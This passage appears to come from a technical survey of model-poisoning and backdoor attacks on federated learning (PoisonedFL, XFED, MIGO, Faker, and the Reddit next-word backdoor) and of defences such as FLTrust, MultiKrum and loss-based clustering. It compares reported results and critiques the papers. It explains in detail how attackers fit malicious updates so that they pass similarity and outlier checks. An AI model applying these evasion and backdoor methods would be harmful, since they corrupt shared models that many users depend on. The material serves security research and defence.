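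| Rule | A Little Is Enough, similar data | ROP, similar data | A Little Is Enough, different data | ROP, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 55.8% | 88.2% | 49.7% | 87.3% |
| Bulyan | 47.1% | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Median | 45.1% | 79.0% | 34.5% | 31.2% |
| Geometric median | 48.7% | 43.2% | 32.9% | 34.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8% | 62.7% | 42.1% | 55.6% |
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | 80.7% | 47.4% | 59.7% | 28.9% |

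MultiKrum is vulnerable to A Little Is Enough, while centred clipping is vulnerable to ROP. MultiKrum selects messages that are close to other clients' messages, so A Little Is Enough passes because it stays near the current mean. ROP messages are easier to reject because they sit near the previous global update. Their perturbation is about as long as an honest client's own deviation from the mean, and the gap between the previous global update and the current honest mean adds to their distance.

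A server that switched to MultiKrum to stop ROP would therefore fail against the older attack. An attacker who does not know the rule can also combine the two ideas, as Özfatura and colleagues do in the 2024 paper. Their hybrid attack applies a small shift to most parameters and a larger one, of 1.5 standard deviations, to a small subset that matters most to the network. They find this subset with a pruning method, designed to remove unneeded connections.

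A large shift in a few parameters adds little to the total distance. If half a per cent of the parameters shift by 1.5σ and the rest by 0.25σ, and all have the same σ, the squared length of the perturbation is only 17 per cent greater than if every parameter had shifted by 0.25σ. MultiKrum's accuracy on similar data fell to about 16 per cent under the hybrid attack. On different data, a version that limited the perturbation in the network's last layer kept accuracy below 23 per cent under every rule tested. The paper did not test sequential centred clipping, although several of its authors had designed it.

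The 2024 experiments also show why centred clipping had seemed to withstand A Little Is Enough. Özfatura and colleagues set τ = 1, increased z, and measured both the difference between the malicious messages and the previous global update and the cosine between the clipped differences of successive rounds.

| z | Length of the difference before clipping | Cosine between successive rounds | Accuracy |
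|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 66% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.98 | 50% |

Above z = 1 the server clips the messages to length 1, but accuracy stays at 50 per cent because clipping doesn't change their direction, which by then is almost the same in every round.

In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, centred clipping nearly matched attack-free accuracy under small shifts from either 5 or 11 attackers. Given these numbers, that is plausible with 5 attackers and z = 0.25. But in the 2022 tests with 10 attackers and β = 0.9, centred clipping with τ = 1 reached only 38 per cent accuracy.

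*Bant* (2025), which proposes a defence based on trust scores, reports that centred clipping and Safeguard lost a good deal of quality under A Little Is Enough, IPM and random gradients, and that both were sensitive to tuning.

Researchers still use the previous global update as the centre. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, for example, clips three times per round with a radius of 10, starting from the previous round's result. Özfatura and colleagues had found centred clipping more likely to diverge at a radius of 10 or more, although a suitable radius depends on the network and the length of its updates.

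The method that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2026 mixes the previous global update into every client's message before aggregation. For the trimmed mean or the median, this is the same as aggregating first and then averaging the result with the previous global update, because shifting or shrinking all the inputs together changes the output in the same way. Like any running average, the result preserves the full size of a shift that stays constant across rounds. The server also adds random noise to each global update to protect privacy, but anyone who has two successive public models and the step size can still recover the previous global update exactly, because the noisy update is the one applied to the model.

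## What attackers can learn from the global models alone

An attacker must know the honest mean h to reverse it. One who cannot see the other clients' updates can still compute the last global update v from two successive global models, as in the ROP attack.

That update mixes honest and malicious contributions. Suppose the server averages ten updates, the honest mean is (3,4), and two malicious clients both send a = (−6,2). The global update is then (1.2,3.6). An attacker who knows the rule and the number of clients can recover the honest mean exactly:

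(v − 0.2a)/0.8 = (3,4).

An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule has to guess how much of a the server accepted. If the server had rejected both malicious updates, v would have been (3,4), and the same formula would give (5.25,4.5), which is 38 per cent too long and about 12.5 degrees off in direction.

The server faces a harder version of this problem, because it does not know which updates were malicious. Otherwise both face the same errors, since the last update is out of date, noisy and dependent on which clients took part. Averaging over rounds helps the attacker as much as the server. In the noise model used above, a running average over 25 honest clients ends up nearly 13 degrees from the true gradient g, so the reversed average has a cosine of about −0.98 with g. An attacker with no data can therefore come close to IPM.

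An attacker can learn little about how much honest clients disagree from the difference between two global models. In the same model, the mean of 25 honest updates is 1.4 times as long as g, while a single honest update is 5 times as long. The attacker sees only the length of the mean, which is a poor guide to how far its own update can stray without standing out.

In a phone network, the attacker also misses many models. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that only the clients selected for a round get the newest model, so the attacker needs enough devices to have at least one selected in most rounds. If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious and the server samples 1,000 per round, the attacker sees about one model in ten. The difference between two models ten rounds apart is the sum of the ten global updates between them.

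### A fixed random direction

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong) presents PoisonedFL, an attack that does not need an estimate of g. It pushes the model in the same randomly chosen direction for the whole run.

The idea came from measuring earlier attacks. The flipping rate is the share of parameters whose sign in a malicious update differs from their sign in the previous round's update. The measurements used MNIST, a server that aggregated with the trimmed mean, and one fake client for every five genuine ones. MPAF, which pulls the global model towards a randomly initialised one, always had a flipping rate above 35 per cent. Fang and colleagues' attack, which had access to all the honest updates, kept a rate of around 10 per cent for nearly 1,000 rounds, while the model's error was high. Over roughly the last 1,500 rounds, the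 rate was above 40 per cent and the model recovered.

Suppose a parameter receives 100 pushes of size 1, and the sign flips independently from one push to the next with a fixed probability. The pushes add up to 100 if the sign never flips, but typically to 29 at a flipping rate of 10 per cent, 14 at 35 per cent and 12 at 40 per cent.

The explanation does not cover every earlier attack, because a perturbation has to be large enough as well as consistent in direction. A Little Is Enough perturbs the honest mean in nearly the same direction every round, yet in these experiments it raised the trimmed mean's error on MNIST only from 2.1 to 2.8 per cent.

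PoisonedFL begins by drawing a vector s whose entries are +1 or −1 at random. Each round then has four steps.

1. The attacker estimates how much each parameter normally changes. It rescales its own last malicious update to the length of the last global update, subtracts it from that global update, takes absolute values and scales the result to length 1.
2. It gives each entry the sign in s.
3. It makes the vector c times as long as the last global update, with c = 8 at the start. Every fake client sends the result.
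4. It tests whether its pushes are getting through, and lowers c if they are not.

The first step is crude. In the example above, the attacker would subtract 0.6a, although only 0.2a had entered the average, so it would estimate typical changes in the ratio 4.8 to 2.4 when the honest ratio was 3 to 4. Even so, using this estimate worked much better against MultiKrum and FLTrust than giving every parameter a change of the same size.

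The effect of the third step can compound from round to round. Under plain averaging with one fake client in six, the malicious part of the global update is 8/6 = 1.33 times as long as the previous global update. If the honest updates are perpendicular to the malicious part, the global update grows by at least a third every round.

The test in the fourth step uses only the global models. The attacker counts the parameters whose total change over the past 50 rounds has the sign given by s. If the server had removed every malicious update, each parameter would match with probability one half, because s is random. With a million parameters, the count would then exceed 501,163 (50.12 per cent) only 1 per cent of the time. If the count is higher than this, the attacker concludes that the pushes are getting through. Otherwise it multiplies c by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5. Because the test is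 so sensitive, c can stay high even when the server blocks most of the pushes.

With a million parameters, the cosine between s and the gradient is typically about 0.001 in size, so a single push barely affects alignment within its round.

### Eight defences

Xie, Fang and Gong simulated 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients for thousands of rounds, with the server sampling 10 per cent of the clients in each round. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer) and Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes). Among the defences, norm bounding shortens long updates to a fixed length, FLAME clusters the clients' models by cosine similarity and removes suspicious clusters, and FLCert trains separate models on ten groups of clients and takes a vote. The table gives error rates.

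| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, MPAF | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 35% | 35% | 90% | 11% | 74% |
| Median | 34% | 61% | 90% | 17% | 71% |
| Trimmed mean | 35% | 68% | 90% | 8% | 54% |
| Norm bounding | 35% | 90% | 90% | 8% | 71% |
| FLTrust | 35% | 34% | 89% | 21% | 67% |
| FLAME | 38% | 37% | 80% | 12% | 28% |
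| FLCert | 38% | 62% | 90% | 18% | 44% |
| FLDetector | 34% | 34% | 90% | 17% | 99% |

PoisonedFL did more damage than any of the seven rival attacks in 32 of the 40 combinations of dataset and defence, even though five of those rivals saw every honest update. With only 5 per cent fake clients on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives an error of 90 per cent, it still broke every defence except MultiKrum and FLAME.

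The filters caught many of the malicious updates, but on Purchase MultiKrum let through 32 per cent of them and FLAME 44 per cent, which was enough for their effects to accumulate.

FLTrust is the surprising case. It weights each client by the cosine between its update and one computed on trusted data, so a random direction should get a weight close to zero. On Purchase, however, a malicious client received on average 0.8 per cent of the round's total weight and an honest one 0.7 per cent, so the 24 or so fake clients in a round held about a fifth of the weight. Xie, Fang and Gong do not explain why a random direction received as much weight as honest updates. The server had only 200 trusted examples for 100 classes, so its reference update was noisy, but that alone should not favour the attacker.

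A reference built from past global updates would probably do worse. On Purchase, between 95 and 100 per cent of the parameters in the accumulated global update had the same sign as in s, depending on the defence. Two sign vectors that agree on 95 per cent of their entries have a cosine of 0.90, so a filter that compared clients with that update would rank the fake clients first.

Xie, Fang and Gong also tried defences designed for their own attack. The first counts how often the signs in each client's update change between rounds, splits the clients into two groups and removes the group whose signs change less. It detected the fake clients accurately until they began flipping the signs of a random share of their update entries each round and shrinking those entries to nearly zero. When they flipped more than about 8 per cent of the entries, detection accuracy fell to zero, and the attack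 still worked.

The second checks for clients whose updates are nearly identical. It failed when each fake client's update included a different random noise vector more than about 1.2 times as long as the push. The third rescales the model's total movement to a fixed length. This lowered the error, but the error remained high because rescaling does not change the movement's direction.

### Clients that do not cooperate

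PoisonedFL's fake clients share one vector s, so somebody has to distribute it. Mouri and colleagues designed XFED for malicious clients that never communicate. Each one trains honestly, then moves the result a distance d in a harmful direction, using the global models it has received to choose d.

For each parameter, the client lists all past changes in the global model. It takes their median and adds four times their median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. If a parameter changed by 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2, the median is 0.2, the deviation is 0.1 and the result is 0.6. One unusual round hardly matters, so the attack's own effect on a few global models does not distort the estimate much. The distance d is the length of the vector of these results. (A parameter that fell by the same amounts would give −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, so the formula treats rising and falling parameters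 differently.)

Mouri and colleagues reason that the server's own steps indicate how much deviation it accepts. With many noisy clients, these steps are much shorter than the distances between honest clients, and the paper does not claim that the two are equal. The factor of four partly makes up for the difference.

In the stronger version of XFED, the client moves against its own "update". As the paper defines its symbols, this is the client's whole trained model w, not the change in it, so the client sends

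(1 − d/‖w‖) w.

A client with w = (30,40) and d = 2 sends (28.8,38.4), which shrinks every weight by 4 per cent. All clients start each round from the same global model, so their trained models are nearly parallel. The malicious clients therefore shift their models in almost the same direction every round without communicating.

The experiments covered six datasets with 20 per cent of clients malicious, mostly in federations of 30 to 200 clients that all took part in every round. On MNIST, with 100 clients and 275 rounds, the attacks cost this many percentage points of accuracy:

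| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Lost to XFED | Lost to PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0% | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| MultiKrum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 4.7 |
| Clipped clustering | 94.1% | 80.1 | 5.6 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 3.6 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 7.2 |

The defences that look for outlying clients and average the rest did worst. Mouri and colleagues attribute this to the choice of d, which keeps malicious clients from looking like outliers. The median and the trimmed mean, which limit each parameter separately, lost much less.

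FLTrust withstood both attacks, which contradicts the earlier result for PoisonedFL. Mouri and colleagues think PoisonedFL is sensitive to its settings and works better in large federations than in small ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because in their test with 10,000 clients on Purchase, FLTrust lost only 3.6 points under PoisonedFL, while the trimmed mean lost 62. The length of training may matter more, because PoisonedFL works by accumulation and had 275 rounds on MNIST here, compared with 6,000 in the original experiments.

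### An ambiguous signal

The MIGO attack, from *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025), uses the same source of information to hide a backdoor. It keeps each malicious model within a certain distance of the global model, and that distance has to shrink during training as honest updates get smaller.

If the global update gets shorter, the honest updates may have shrunk, or the attacker's own, or both. MIGO compares the trends of the last two rounds. If the global update shrank while the attacker's updates grew, the honest ones must have shrunk, so the attacker lowers its estimate. If the global update and the attacker's updates both shrank, the cause is unclear and the attacker holds back.

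Suppose the old estimate was 1.0 and the global update fell from 0.8 to 0.6. Blending old and new equally gives 0.8. If the attacker's updates are shorter than the global update, MIGO takes the larger of two candidates, so the new estimate is 0.8 in the clear case and 1.0 in the unclear one. If the attacker's updates are longer, it takes the smaller, which is 0.6 in both cases, so the algorithm as printed does not account for the ambiguity it was designed to handle.

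The estimate still worked well enough in practice. On CIFAR-10, doubling it generally gave a length between those of the shortest and longest honest updates. Neves simulated 1,000 clients, ten per round, and began the attack late in training. With 1 per cent of clients malicious for 300 rounds, success rates for the three kinds of backdoor peaked at 93 to 99 per cent. A single malicious client in 1,000, active about 15 times in 1,000 rounds, reached 79 to 97 per cent. With three malicious clients in every round of ten, MIGO evaded all ten defences tested, with peak rates between 72 and 100 per cent.

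### How many clients an attacker can control

These attacks do not require access to honest updates, but they still require control of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that attackers who rewrite updates could realistically control at most 0.01 per cent of clients, and they base much of their case on cost. A phone that the attacker can buy and modify costs about 25 dollars. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, controlling 0.01 per cent of clients would cost 2.5 million dollars, and controlling 20 per cent would cost 5 billion. The attacker must also evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. The researchers argue that a team with that much access could earn more from stolen passwords or advertising fraud.

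They also argue that sampling protects the server, because most rounds contain no malicious client. If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious and the server samples 50 per round, a malicious client appears in about one round in 200. With 5,000 clients per round, which they give as the upper end for production systems, one would appear in about 39 per cent of rounds.

Their claim that plain averaging is highly robust at such shares is weaker than it looks. They measure the highest accuracy that the model reaches at any point in training. Against plain averaging, their attack sends an enormous update that stops all further learning once the server samples a malicious client. A model that trained well for 200 rounds and was then ruined would still score well. (The fall of ten points on handwriting comes from their introduction. Their results section puts it at about two.)

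Their case for norm bounding is stronger and holds even against an attack as consistent as PoisonedFL. If the server shortens every update to a length of at most τ before averaging, malicious clients who make up a share M of the population can move the model by at most Mτ per round on average, however the server samples. Over 10,000 rounds, 0.01 per cent of clients can move the model by at most τ, about the length of one honest update, while one client in six can move it by up to 1,667τ.

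Whether a large share is realistic therefore depends on how easily an attacker can add accounts. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, argue that the two sides have different systems in mind. Gboard and Siri can keep out fake clients, while an app built on third-party software or a network of cheap cameras may not be able to. Houmansadr also co-wrote the paper that set the low limits.

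They propose a mixed attacker, who compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on the stolen data and gives synthetic images to many fake clients. They assume that a hijacked device costs one dollar and that one in a hundred has the target app. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients, median aggregation and 20 per cent of clients malicious, the best accuracy under attack was:

| Attacker | Cost | Accuracy |
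|---|---|---|
| 251 fake clients running MPAF | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 compromised, 247 fake | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

One real client's data closed most of the gap, even though it included no images from three of the ten classes. PoisonedFL, which needs no data, reduced the median's accuracy to random guessing on the same dataset with a slightly smaller share of fake clients.

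Mouri and colleagues argue that plain averaging is not enough. They think attackers are more likely to gain a large share of clients through malware than through fake accounts, which have to pass device checks. Malware that acts alone doesn't need coordination, but it still has to infect the devices. Their experiments used between 1 and 30 per cent malicious clients, so they did not test 0.01 per cent.

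Others have tried to work within the lower limits, with varying care. *BadSampler* (2024), another poisoning attack, follows all of Shejwalkar and colleagues' parameter ranges. Neves cites Shejwalkar and colleagues to support 1 per cent as realistic, but their limit for attackers who manipulate updates, as MIGO does, is 0.01 per cent.

Neves also placed backdoors with over 90 per cent success in a simulated federation of 20 institutions, four of them malicious. The obstacle for an attacker in such a federation is gaining control of the institutions. Xie, Fang and Gong concede that verified banks and hospitals are harder to compromise or fake. Mouri and colleagues call a breach of several such organisations extremely difficult, although most of their own experiments assume that it has happened.

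## Updates fitted to pass the similarity test

An attacker who knows that the server checks cosine similarity can look for the most harmful update that still passes. FLTrust weights each rescaled update by its cosine with the server's own update r, and a short calculation gives the worst case for this rule.

### The worst angle

Let r have length 1, and consider a rescaled update at an angle φ from r. Its weight is cos φ, and its components have length cos φ along r and sin φ perpendicular to r. After weighting, it pushes the global update by cos²φ along r and by cos φ sin φ perpendicular to r.

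| Angle from r | Weight | Push along r | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55° | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 70° | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sideways push equals ½ sin 2φ, so it peaks at 45 degrees if the total weight of all clients stays fixed. In practice the total weight shrinks a little as φ grows, because malicious clients at a larger angle have less weight, so the attacker's best angle is somewhat larger than 45 degrees.

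Suppose 20 honest clients each have a cosine of 0.2 with r, a typical value in the noise model above, and 5 malicious clients all send the same update at 55 degrees to r.

| Clients | Total weight | Push along r | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 honest | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 malicious | 2.87 | 1.65 | 2.35 |
| All 25 | 6.87 | 2.45 | 2.35 |

The global update is about 44 degrees away from r. The malicious clients are one fifth of the total but hold 42 per cent of the weight, because their updates match r better than the honest ones do. If their updates were 70 degrees from r, the global update would be 49 degrees away from r, but shorter.

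The zero in the honest row assumes that the honest clients' sideways parts cancel, which they don't do in a single round. Twenty random directions leave a sideways push of about 0.88. That push averages out over many rounds because its direction changes each time, while the malicious push can keep the same direction.

If r matched the direction of the true gradient g exactly, this attack would do little harm. After division by the total weight, the global update extends 0.36 along r, compared with 0.20 when every client is honest, so with small steps the loss would fall faster under attack. As the model drifted sideways, the gradient and r would also start to point back against the drift.

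The damage comes from errors in r. Suppose r is an angle δ away from g, and the malicious updates lean away from r on the side opposite to g. Each one then pushes along g by cos φ cos(φ + δ). This is lowest at φ = 90° − δ/2, where it equals −sin²(δ/2). An honest client whose cosine with g is c pushes along g by about c² cos δ. With H honest and m malicious clients, the global update points away from g once

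cos δ < m/(m + 2Hc²).

With 5 malicious clients, 20 honest ones and c = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.76, so the attack reverses progress when r is more than 41 degrees off. The errors in the earlier historical-reference example added up to 40 degrees. Worker momentum with β = 0.9 raises c to 0.66 and the limit to 77 degrees.

### A cosine penalty in a backdoor attack

Attackers fitted updates to a similarity test before FLTrust existed. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor with a single client. Averaging dilutes one client's contribution, so the attacker trains a backdoored model X, takes its difference from the global model G, and multiplies the difference by a factor γ. It sends

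G + γ(X − G).

With γ = 100 in their experiments, the average lands on X, and the server has replaced its model with the attacker's.

Such a long update is easy to spot. Suppose the server measures the cosine between each submitted model and G. If G has length 1 and X − G is 0.05 long and perpendicular to G, the cosine between X and G is 0.999. After scaling by 100 it falls to 0.20. The attacker can use a smaller γ, but it can also train X to pass the test by minimising

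α · (classification loss) + (1 − α) · (1 − cos(X, G)).

The classification loss covers both normal examples and backdoored ones. A smaller α puts more emphasis on passing.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The backdoor made it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Training with the penalty gave higher backdoor accuracy than training without it and scaling the update afterwards, while the cosine with G stayed high. They show this only in a plot for one sentence, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

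They also considered a server that compares updates with each other. Honest updates were almost perpendicular to one another, and their pairwise cosines had a variance of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. Scaling doesn't change an update's direction, so the attacker's update was also almost perpendicular to the others and did not stand out.

A backdoor does not need to oppose the true gradient, so these results are weak evidence of how much an attacker could slow training. The method is general, though, because an attacker can add any test it can compute to its own training objective.

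### The attack on FLTrust by its designers

Cao and colleagues attacked their own rule in this way, using a general framework by Fang and colleagues. Their attacker maximises

sᵀ(v − v′),

where v is the global update without an attack, v′ is the global update with it, and s lists the signs of v. If v = (0.3,−0.2) and the attack changes it to (0.1,0.1), the score is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

The attacker knows every client's update and the server's. It starts with the malicious updates produced by Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean. For one malicious client at a time, it adds a tiny random vector to the client's update and measures how the score changes. It then moves the update along the random vector in proportion to that change and rescales the result to length 1. The attacker makes ten passes over the malicious clients, repeating this step ten times for each client in each pass.

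The table compares FLTrust's error rates for the starting point and the optimised attack, with 20 per cent of clients malicious. In the columns on the right, 80 per cent of the server's 100 root examples came from one class. HAR contains motion data from smartphones, and CH-MNIST contains images of tissue from cancer patients.

| Dataset | Balanced root data: starting attack | Balanced: optimised | Biased root data: no attack | Biased: starting attack | Biased: optimised |
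|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar clients | 4% | 4% | 5% | 46% | 90% |
| MNIST, different clients | 6% | 6% | 11% | 16% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14% | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| HAR | 5% | 5% | 7% | 14% | 48% |
| CH-MNIST | 13% | 13% | 13% | 20% | 89% |

With balanced root data, the optimisation added nothing on any dataset, possibly because the search was too weak. The CIFAR-10 network has about 270,000 parameters, so the best combination of 100 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the direction of steepest ascent.

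A weak search does not seem to be the whole reason. When the server's reference was biased, the same search found updates that did far more damage than its starting point, as the calculation above predicts. With a good reference, attackers could probably do less damage.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. Their objective also covers only one round, so it does not favour pushes that point the same way in every round. The rule became fragile after a small change, in which the server added its own update to the average with a weight of 1. The error on MNIST with different clients then stayed at 10 per cent or less under the older attacks but reached 94 per cent under the optimised one. They attribute this weakness to the small root dataset, but this does not explain why only one attack exploited it.

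### Faker

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2023 with an attack called Faker. It needs a single malicious client, which knows only its own trained model and the server's defence. The client uses its honest model w as a stand-in for the server's reference and multiplies each parameter of w by a positive factor. It chooses the factors to maximise the product of the new model's similarity to w and the sum of the factors, a proxy for how different the two models are.

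In the experiments, the attacker uses only two scaling factors, one for a single layer and one for the rest of the network. This is enough because cosine similarity is computed over all parameters together. If one layer holds 10 per cent of the model's squared length and the attacker multiplies it by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged, the new model has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the old one.

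The attacker changes the constraint to suit other tests. Against a server that rejects long models, it chooses factors that keep the total length at or below that of w. Against Krum, which selects by distance, it stays closer to w than the last global model is. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, Krum selected a Faker model in all 100 rounds, compared with at most 9 per cent of rounds for two older attacks. On MNIST, with five classes per client, Krum's error rose from 48 to 66 per cent. Under the length test, error rose by 7 points on MNIST and from 52 to 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, the level of random guessing.

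The next table gives the error rates under FLTrust, again with 20 of 100 clients malicious. The older attack is adapted from Fang and colleagues' method.

| Dataset and split | No attack | Older attack | Faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar data | 7% | 4% | 12% |
| MNIST, five classes per client | 9% | 8% | 90% |
| MNIST, two classes per client | 12% | 30% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST, similar data | 15% | 18% | 23% |
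| Fashion-MNIST, five classes per client | 17% | 30% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 41% | 75% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, five classes per client | 55% | 83% | 85% |

According to the abstract, Faker outperforms competing attacks even with a single malicious client. Against FLTrust, one malicious client in 100 raised the error by only one to three points.

### Why the verdicts differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that matters.

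| | Cao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's objective | Largest change in one round against the unattacked update | Similarity to its own model times the sum of the scaling factors |
| Search | 100 random steps per client | A formula for one factor, with the other set in advance |
| Attacker's knowledge | All updates, including the server's | Its own model and the defence |
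| Vectors in the cosine test | Updates | Whole models, as the paper describes FLTrust |
| Clients' CIFAR-10 data | Half of each class goes to one group of ten clients | All ten classes, or five per client |
| FLTrust's CIFAR-10 error, without and with the attack | 18%, 20% | 41%, 77% (similar data) |

Faker's attacker knows less and searches less, so a better attack is unlikely to be the explanation. The fourth row matters more. A cosine test on the clients' whole models rejects almost no one, because those models are nearly parallel. Wang and colleagues report that FLTrust accepted every malicious model in every round, under the older attacks as well as Faker. Cao and colleagues defined FLTrust to compare updates, which is a much harder test to pass.

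Suppose the global model is (30,40) and honest training moves it to (29.7,40.4). The attacker multiplies the first parameter by 1.5 and sends (44.55,40.4). The cosine between this model and the honest one is 0.98. But the honest update is (−0.3,0.4) and the attacker's is (14.55,0.4). The cosine between these updates is −0.58, so FLTrust would give the attacker zero weight. A factor above 1 pushes weights away from zero, and it passes FLTrust's test only if honest training pushes them the same way.

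This difference can't explain everything, since Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce FLTrust's published CIFAR-10 results either. FLTrust may be weaker on that dataset than its first results suggested. But Faker is poor evidence of how easily an attacker can fit an update to FLTrust's actual test.

Wang and colleagues propose that the server compute similarity on a random half of the parameters, which it picks after receiving all the models. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, this cut FLTrust's error under Faker from 90 to 10 per cent on MNIST and from 85 to 55 per cent on CIFAR-10, the level without an attack.

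It is unclear why this should work. In a model with many thousands of parameters, a random half contains about half of each layer, so the cosine on that half is almost the same as on the whole model. In the example with one enlarged layer, the cosine would still be about 0.76. In all 54 settings where the paper compares them, the defence's error rates also match to two decimal places those of another defence, which tests models on clean data. That would make sense if both removed exactly the malicious models, but the paper doesn't explain how checking a random half would achieve this.

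### Scoring by loss

A server with trusted data can ignore the direction of updates and measure how well each client's model performs. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, compute the loss of every submitted model on the server's data. They split the losses into two groups using k-means clustering, initialized at the lowest and highest losses. The server then averages the models in the low-loss group.

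Their argument for robustness is short. Let f be the true loss and suppose that the loss on the server's data differs from f by at most d for every model. If the server adopts the single model with the lowest measured loss, that loss is no higher than the honest clients' average. Converting between measured and true loss costs at most d each way, so

f(new model) ≤ average f of the honest models + 2d.

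The malicious models do not appear in the bound at all, however many there are.

The bound applies to a server that picks one model, but the actual method averages a group of models. Kritharakis and colleagues also state that d shrinks in proportion to 1/M for M trusted examples. Sampling error is of order 1/√M even for one fixed model, so d can't shrink as fast as 1/M. With 5,000 examples, 1/√M is 0.014 and 1/M is 0.0002.

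They tested ten clients with similar data. Five became malicious at round 15 of 50, and each acted alone. The table gives test accuracy.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, wrong labels | CIFAR-10, reversed updates | MNIST, wrong labels | MNIST, reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based | 64.9% | 65.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| MultiKrum | 65.1% | 65.5% | 49.8% | 98.3% |
| Median | 33.2% | 2.3% | 41.3% | 10.0% |
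| Plain average | 31.8% | 1.9% | 36.7% | 9.8% |

Without an attack, the loss-based rule reached 67.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. The comparison favours the loss-based rule because the median and MultiKrum both need an honest majority. The rule also had about 5,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images for scoring, as many as each client had for training and 50 times as many as in FLTrust's root dataset.

The method assumes that every client takes part in every round and that clients hold similar data. The second assumption is hard to drop. Bagdasaryan and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 model that was already 91 per cent accurate, with 100 honest clients whose data differed. Over 100 rounds, 28 clients submitted at least one model with 10 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing. A loss test would have rejected those models.

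No attack in the experiments targeted the clustering step, but such an attack looks easy to build. If five honest models have a loss of 1.0 and five malicious ones a loss of 2.5, the clustering separates them. If one attacker instead sends a nonsense model with a loss of 100, the clustering starts from 1.0 and 100 and groups the other four malicious models with the honest ones. The server then averages all nine.

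### Voting on signs

Benjamin and colleagues object to cosine similarity because a few large entries can dominate it. Suppose an honest update has 10 entries of size 30 and 990 entries of size 1. An attacker copies the 10 large entries and flips the signs of the rest. The cosine between the two updates is (9,000 − 990)/9,990 = 0.80, although 99 per cent of their entries have opposite signs.

Their defence is the sign vote that withstood IPM. Before the vote, the server shortens long updates to the median length, caps each entry at the median size for that parameter, and keeps only the largest 10 per cent of each client's entries. Clients then earn weight by agreeing with others on most signs, and the server averages only the entries that match the winning sign.

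The vote depends on the three preparatory steps. In the CIFAR-10 test with 2 of 5 clients malicious, the full method kept an F1 score of at least 0.72 under six attacks. With the same voting but without the steps, the score was 0.03 under A Little Is Enough and 0.02 under an attack that sends very long updates. When there was no attack, the steps lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.81.

The defence needs an honest majority but no trusted data. With 64 clients, it worked when 48 per cent were malicious and failed beyond 50 per cent. Because it compares every pair of clients, its computation grows with the square of their number, so Benjamin and colleagues intend it for federations of organisations, not phone networks.

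The seven attacks in the main comparison all predate the defence. An attacker who knew the defence could exploit the order of its steps. The server compares clients on all their entries but counts votes from only the largest 10 per cent. A malicious client could give 90 per cent of its entries the honest sign and a tiny size, and make the other 10 per cent large with the sign reversed. It would earn a high weight because it agreed with the honest clients on most signs, but all its votes would be reversed.

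### Reading the compressor's output

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* uses the compression itself as a test. The server decompresses each update, brings the updates to a common scale, and compresses them again with a method that keeps the error within a set tolerance. It then records five numbers for each client:

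- the length of the error relative to the update
- the cosine between the update and its compressed version
- the mean squared error
- the change in the share of entries near zero
- the compression ratio

The server gives more weight to clients whose five numbers are close to the majority's, and takes a weighted median of the updates. It does the second compression itself, so a client can't gain anything by misreporting these numbers.

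With 9 of 25 clients malicious, the defence was the most accurate of seven methods in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the other 11. It assumes that most clients are honest and that all clients have similar data, because honest updates form a clear group only if they respond similarly to compression.

The paper argues that attackers cannot do much damage without changing the five numbers. That argument applies to one round at a time, whereas A Little Is Enough does its damage through small shifts that add up over many rounds.

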